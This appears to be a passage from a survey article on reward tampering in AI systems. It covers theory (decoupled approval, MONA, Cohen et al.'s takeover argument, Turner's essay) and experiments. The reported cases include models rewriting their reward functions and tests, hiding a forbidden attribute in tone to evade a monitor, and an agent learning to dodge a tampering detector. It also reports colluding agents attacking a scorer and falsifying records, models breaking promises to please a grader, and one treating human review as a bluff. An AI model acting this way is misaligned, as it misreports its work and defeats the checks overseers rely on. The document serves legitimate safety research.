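|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 6 | 5 |

With ordinary approval, only tampering gets the extra 10. With decoupled approval, the agent is tampering half the time whichever action it asks about, so both averages rise by 5 and work keeps its lead of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that the expected policy update is then the same as it would be without corruption, even if the overseer doesn't notice the tampering.

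The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to a rating whichever action the agent asked about. This assumption fails if tampering raises only the ratings of tampering, for instance if the agent persuades the overseer that persuasion is good. In the example, the average ratings would then be 1 for work and 5 for tampering, and the agent would learn to tamper. But if it initially tampered only 5 per cent of the time, the averages would be 1 and 0.5, and training would still favour work. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can still work in such cases when tampering is rare enough, but they have not proved it.

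They tried the method on the apple task with two learning algorithms, Q-learning and policy gradient, which adjusts the policy directly. They counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the number the program had written.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average intended score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| Same learner, penalised by a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
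| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Baseline trained on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the reduction in tampering came from using approval feedback and not planning ahead. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and with policy gradients the rate fell to that of the baseline agent, which never had an incentive to move the blocks.

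Relying on spotting tampering is risky because an agent can learn to evade the detector. The detector caught every tampering episode when the agent had been trained without it. But an agent trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

These are early results. Uesato and colleagues averaged over only two training runs per agent, and most runs took about 100 million steps. The overseer was a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. A human overseer would be slower and less accurate, and would have to rate actions whose results nobody sees.

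### Planning only as far as the overseer can see

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply approval to language models as well as grids. They are concerned with *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns undeserved reward through several steps that would not be enough on their own. It might, for instance, disable a sensor now to exploit the gap later. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary learner chooses each action to maximise

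immediate reward + all expected later rewards

whereas MONA trains it to maximise

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The overseer's approval is a forecast of how much the action will help later. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only from steps the overseer thinks are useful. Farquhar and colleagues use an influence diagram to prove that the agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards. It still has a control incentive on the present approval, so it may try to mislead the overseer about what it is doing now.

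In the MONA sensor-tampering test, an agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. Each delivered box adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent delivers one box in 10 steps, as intended, it earns 0.90. If it blocks the camera with a box and still delivers both in 25 steps, it earns 1.75. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. Its approval signal came from the values of a policy that already did the task properly. Adding noise to these values meant that the agent had to plan further ahead to do well, but even with a lot of noise, some planning horizons gave good results without camera blocking.

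The other two experiments use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In one, the model writes test cases for a programming problem, then writes code and gets a reward for passing its own tests. The overseer checks that the tests are correct but not that they cover the whole problem. Over ten runs, ordinary training produced correct tests that were trivial to pass, for example because they all had the same answer, and code that did badly on a separate set of good tests. With the same rewards, MONA produced a lower observed score but better code, because passing the tests later did not reinforce writing easy ones.

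In the remaining test, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the right decision always matches the applicant's nationality but matches the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. The model given ordinary training scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had hidden the nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, this model's score fell sharply. The MONA model's score hardly changed, and was about as high as is possible without using nationality.

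The monitor may not have caused the model to hide its reasoning. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but ordinary training still produced the hidden code. They think the model tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

### What MONA gives up

Approval protects an agent's training only if the approval doesn't depend on the results of the agent's actions. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The model being trained learned to influence the frozen copy through tone, and the reward hacking returned. A human overseer who finishes the task before rating the agent could be influenced in the same way.

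An agent that ignores results learns only strategies whose value its overseer can foresee, so it will miss other good ones. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found "Move 37", a brilliant move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. They argue that MONA can still exceed human performance, because recognising a good plan is easier than devising one. In early 2025 they advised developers not to train current systems with MONA and to watch for reward hacking instead. They expected the method's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks for later systems whose plans people could no longer check.

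MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit in a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and a very capable agent might need very small steps.

### Which goal do the rewards describe?

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that rewards leave an advanced agent's goal ambiguous even if they have always been correct. When designers send a large reward because something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

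Suppose a heating agent has two hypotheses about its reward. The *task hypothesis* is that the reward depends on the temperature of the room, and the *signal hypothesis* is that the reward is whatever number the sensor sends. Both fit all the agent's experience so far, because the sensor has always been accurate. The agent can tell them apart by holding a lamp next to the sensor for one step.

Suppose honest heating earns a reward of 0.6 per step, and the lamp earns 1 if the signal hypothesis is true and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, a successful test of the lamp raises the total discounted reward from 60 to 100, and a failed test loses 0.6. The test is therefore worth trying if the agent assigns the signal hypothesis a probability above about 1.5 per cent. The lamp does raise the reward the agent receives, so the agent keeps using it. The threshold for the delusion box was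 much higher because that calculation allowed for an agent that never returned to honest work.

The argument depends on several premises:

- The agent is capable enough to think of the signal hypothesis.
- It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the task hypothesis.
- It plans ahead and finds the test worth its cost.
- Some action open to it can change the signal.
- It can outmanoeuvre people who try to stop it.

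Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* explains the last two premises. Internet access could give an agent many complex ways to act, and a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a weaker opponent at any winnable game. Cohen and colleagues need these premises for their most serious conclusion. In a summary for The Decoder, they write that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The ambiguity alone doesn't imply this, since a heating agent that can affect only its lamp would be useless but not dangerous.

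Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses the objection that training with rewards may not produce an agent that pursues reward. Langlois and Everitt's simulation test gave this objection some support. The objection limits the argument to agents that plan by predicting their rewards.

Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways to avoid the problem: myopia, imitation learning, quantilisation, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning. They have concerns about all of them. Myopia, which means considering only the next step, would make the heating agent much less willing to experiment. The agent would use the lamp only if it assigned the signal hypothesis a probability above 60 per cent. But an agent that confident would tamper whenever the lamp was within reach.

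*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) studies a risk-averse, or *pessimistic*, agent, which can resist even then. Suppose the heating agent judges each plan by the worst result that any credible hypothesis predicts. Heating the room earns 0.6 under both hypotheses, while using the lamp earns 0 under the task hypothesis, so the agent heats the room and never runs the test. This works only while the agent considers the task hypothesis credible. The same caution would stop it from trying a better way to heat the room if any credible hypothesis predicted that the new method would fail.

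## Do trained AI systems tamper with their feedback?

Theorists can prove what a quantiliser or a pessimistic agent will do because its designers wrote down its planning rule. Companies train a language model to predict text and then reward it for good answers, without writing down a planning rule, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what it ends up pursuing.

### A language model in the loop

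A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly gives text to a model and carries out the commands in its replies. For example, an agent that repairs software reads a request, opens a file, edits it and runs tests. Such agents roughly fit the cybernetic loop.

| Part of the loop | In a language-model agent |
|---|---|
| sensors | the output of tools, such as the contents of a file |
| internal state | the text the model is currently reading (its *context*) and any memory files |
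| actions | calls to tools, and messages to people |
| reward process | tests, human ratings and other models that act as graders |

The length of a step is unclear. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) sets out the usual mathematics of training, in which every token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, the state is the question plus the answer so far, and the reward is for the whole answer. An agent that writes 2,000 tokens and makes five tool calls has taken 2,000 actions by this definition, but five if only tool calls count as actions.

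Sensors and memory are also hard to separate, because the model's own words and the output of its tools end up in the same text. If the model writes down a made-up test result, as happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine, it may later treat it as an observation. Memory files are partly in the environment, since anyone with access to the disk can change what the agent remembers.

In training, rewards change a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output. After release the weights usually stay fixed, but *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that models can still adapt through their context. A released model often gets no reward. When it runs a customer's tests, the results give it information but don't change its weights. If it tampers with those tests, it may be repeating something it learned in training, or acting as if a grader were watching,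 rather than responding to an incentive in its present situation.

### Passing a test without doing the work

Suppose a model has to write a sorting program, and ten tests determine its reward. The model could write code that recognises the ten test inputs and prints the expected answers. The tests would still run as intended, so the model would have exploited a badly specified reward without changing the reward process. Replacing the tests with ones that always pass would be reward-function tampering, and falsifying the log from which a grader reads the results would be input tampering.

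Researchers often call all of this *reward hacking*, but the remedies differ. More varied tests would stop a model from relying on memorised answers, but wouldn't help against a model that can rewrite the tests. Africa and Ting (2026) make a similar distinction in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They use "wireheading" for manipulating the measurement that produces the reward, and argue that preventing it requires systems in which the agent doesn't control that measurement.

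### Experiments on tampering

In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, the best-known early experiment on reward tampering in language models. They trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. They then gave the models a chance to rewrite their own reward function, which the models had never been trained to do. The models did so in less than 1 per cent of trials. Retraining them not to game the earlier environments didn't eliminate the behaviour, and neither did training them to be harmless.

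The result shows that a model can go from milder forms of gaming to tampering without having practised tampering. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats this as weak evidence about ordinary systems, because such a series of environments may never arise in normal training.

Tampering is easier to produce if training rewards it. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers gave a model write access to the program that tested its code, and the model replaced the tests with ones that always pass. They designed this set-up to study reward hacking under controlled conditions, so the result doesn't show how often a model would find such an opportunity by itself.

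Africa and Ting let models grade themselves. They first prove that manipulation beats honest work if it always earns the maximum reward of 1 and is always available. Suppose honest work earns at most 0.6 per step. One honest step followed by constant manipulation is worth at most

0.6 + γ/(1 − γ)

while manipulating from the start is worth

1 + γ/(1 − γ)

The agent therefore loses at least 0.4 with each honest step, for any discount factor γ. The delusion box had a threshold because the agent was unsure that the box existed, but there is no such uncertainty here.

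They then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising news articles. In the first condition, an external measure of accuracy set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

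When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With external rewards, its accuracy was about 0.20. On average, the self-assigned grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the gap. The rest is due to overconfidence or to the accuracy measure. That measure compares a summary's wording with a reference summary's, so it can give a good summary a low score.

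The researchers asked the models to grade their own work and used the grade as the reward, so the models did not have to discover a way to tamper. In arithmetic, Mistral kept an accuracy of about 0.75 while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to do a task and exaggerate its success at the same time.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four larger models text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds. The prompts showed the grid and the available moves but didn't explain the goal. Each model played 100 episodes in each grid, and the researchers compared its observed reward with a hidden score for the intended behaviour.

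| Grid | Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Tomato Watering | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

Of these grids, only Tomato Watering lets the agent tamper with its input, through a square that makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini's scores are consistent with using that square, but its observed reward was far below the possible maximum of about 55, so it didn't exploit the square thoroughly. In Absent Supervisor, the models took the forbidden shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, which suggests that they were ignoring supervision rather than evading it.

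Good scores can be misleading too. The hidden score in Safe Interruptibility rewards an agent for not resisting interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the observed reward. This raised the observed reward but not the hidden score, because the models settled on a locally rewarding strategy before finding the intended one. The result is mostly evidence about badly specified rewards and provides little evidence about whether a model would change the reward process.

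Learning to exploit rewards may also affect a model's behaviour in other situations. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), it found that training on overt reward hacking makes models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. *Inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions ask for or permit the exploit, partly prevents this. The exploit earns the same reward with or without these instructions, so the reward alone doesn't determine what the model learns.

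### Cheating in evaluations

Models also cheat in evaluations not designed to provoke it. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, so the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating.

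| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, although all come from the same model and tasks. METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the evaluation and using strategies the task forbids, so the results don't show how often the model changed the scoring process itself. The wording of the instructions may also have affected how often it cheated.

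METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was obvious enough to detect. If a later model showed much less cheating, it might be cheating less or just hiding it better. When Uesato and colleagues trained an agent against a tampering detector, the agent got better at hiding its tampering.

A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises OpenAI's early account, which was that the agents were trying to steal the solutions.

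METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that faults in the benchmark made impossible, and they were looking for a general way to get a passing score anyway.

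Some of this was attempted reward-function tampering and some was input tampering. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they tried to falsify the records of their actions. They succeeded, only on a small scale, in parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat.

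METR based its account of the agents' motives on what the agents wrote in their messages and reasoning. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse this material, though they describe such agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and declined to take part, in a case quoted in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong.

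### Turner's argument

It is tempting to explain all this by saying that training on reward produces systems that seek reward. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that this usually doesn't follow. The essay concerns *policy-gradient* methods that don't plan with a model of the world, which include common ways of training language models. In simplified form, these methods change a model by

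step size × (reward − average reward) × the direction that makes the chosen action more likely

Suppose a robot puts some rubbish in a bin and gets a reward of 1, when its average reward is 0.4. Training then makes that action more likely in similar situations by strengthening whatever led to it, which was probably the robot's recognition of rubbish and bins. This can happen even if the robot has no representation of the reward.

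Turner then imagines that the robot learns that a button controls its reward. Pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing, and the robot would eventually stop collecting rubbish. A robot that cares about collecting rubbish therefore has a reason not to press the button, just as Omohundro's chess program has a reason not to become a poet.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce agents that pursue reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, for example, yet people don't make that their main goal. Training that selects for reward also selects for anything that reliably goes with it, such as clean floors.

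Another objection relies on proofs that some learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward, but those proofs require the agent to explore thoroughly, which real agents don't do. For example, if a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of tampering in each training episode, there is about a 61 per cent chance that it never tampers in 5,000 episodes, in which case the large reward for tampering never affects its training.

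Turner acknowledges limits to the argument. If an agent already acts because it expects reward, training can strengthen that motive. His example is someone who thinks about how rewarding a pizza will be before eating it. Language models may be especially prone to this, because they are trained on text about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner says he had not yet analysed how this earlier training affects his argument.

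*When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports a broader reply from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that reward is the target of a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is clearest for agents that plan by predicting their future reward, such as AIXI and the agents in Cohen and colleagues' argument.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

The two explanations often predict the same behaviour.

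| Situation | If the model seeks reward | If training only reinforced particular behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| It meets a flaw that it exploited in training | exploits it again | exploits it again |
| It gets a new chance to tamper | tampers if it expects more reward | tampers only if this resembles something it has learned |
| It changes its mind about what the grader rewards | follows the new belief | changes little |

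Africa and Ting's experiment doesn't distinguish between them. Their training method was a policy gradient, which makes high grades more likely simply because those grades have earned more reward, so the models could inflate their grades without any concept of reward.

Denison's result mostly favours Turner. The models had practised gaming their environments and could easily have raised their reward, but they almost never did. The few cases of tampering could have come from a general habit of gaming.

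The Hugging Face attack fits the idea of reward-seeking better, since the agents put great effort into getting a score without doing the work it was supposed to measure. But Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward. Agents with impossible tasks never had that choice. Some also risked their own scores by running experiments to help the others, which is odd for an agent that cares only about its own reward, though less odd for those that believed they had already spoiled their own chances.

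### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested the last row of the table directly. They further trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured whose preference each followed.

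The documents had to give the grader a preference that conflicted with someone else's, because in early trials, models that learned only one authority's preference tended to attribute it to the others as well. A model acting to please users might therefore have followed the grader's preference as if it were theirs. The documents also never described AI systems adopting either style, because such descriptions would have given the model an example to imitate.

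They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points during training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The later versions followed the grader more strongly on average across 14 coding evaluations. The balance between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by using it. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set said the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

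| What the model had learned about the grader | Early version of o3 | Late version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| It rewards completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| It rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise and gave up the task, although leadership supposedly wanted the task completed. An honest model would also keep its promise, but it would not break it nearly ten times as often after learning that the grader rewarded something else. This behavior comes close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

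Højmark and colleagues also tested models that had learned in training to change the files that tested their code. On short Python tasks, this training raised the grader's influence over one feature of coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so the models had probably learned something broader than how to change them.

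This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but it comes from one training run of one family of models, and mostly short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't measure. The experiment concerns what a model does to score well with its grader, and the promise test didn't require it to tamper with the grader.

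The result counts against Turner's expectation that reward will not become a main motive, but it is compatible with his account of how training works. A model that already reasons about its grader may score higher as a result, and training would then reinforce that reasoning. OpenAI found signs of this in *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026). During the same stage of o3's training, the model reasoned increasingly about how its work would be graded or monitored, even in tests where the total length of its reasoning hardly changed. Successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training environments, so learned exploits are unlikely to fully explain the increase. OpenAI also ran some of the evaluations from Anthropic's 2025 study and found no misaligned behaviour on them.

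Safety training had mixed effects on how often the model reasoned about grading or oversight. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, such reasoning fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In an impossible programming task, the reasoning fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. OpenAI could not yet say whether the model in the first test had better motives or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

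*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test of the same model, in which an instruction conflicts with a hint about what earns reward. The late version followed the hint more often than the early version or the released o3. It sometimes did so even when the prompt said that humans would review its reasoning, and in some cases it concluded that this was a bluff.

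It remains unclear whether such a model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Either kind of model would try to please a grader that could still affect it. If the grader lost that power, a model that had pursued approval only as a means would have no reason to please it. An attempt to infer which kind o3 was from its reasoning in the toy environment was inconclusive, because its reasoning about the test's real purpose was so convoluted that it allowed almost any interpretation.
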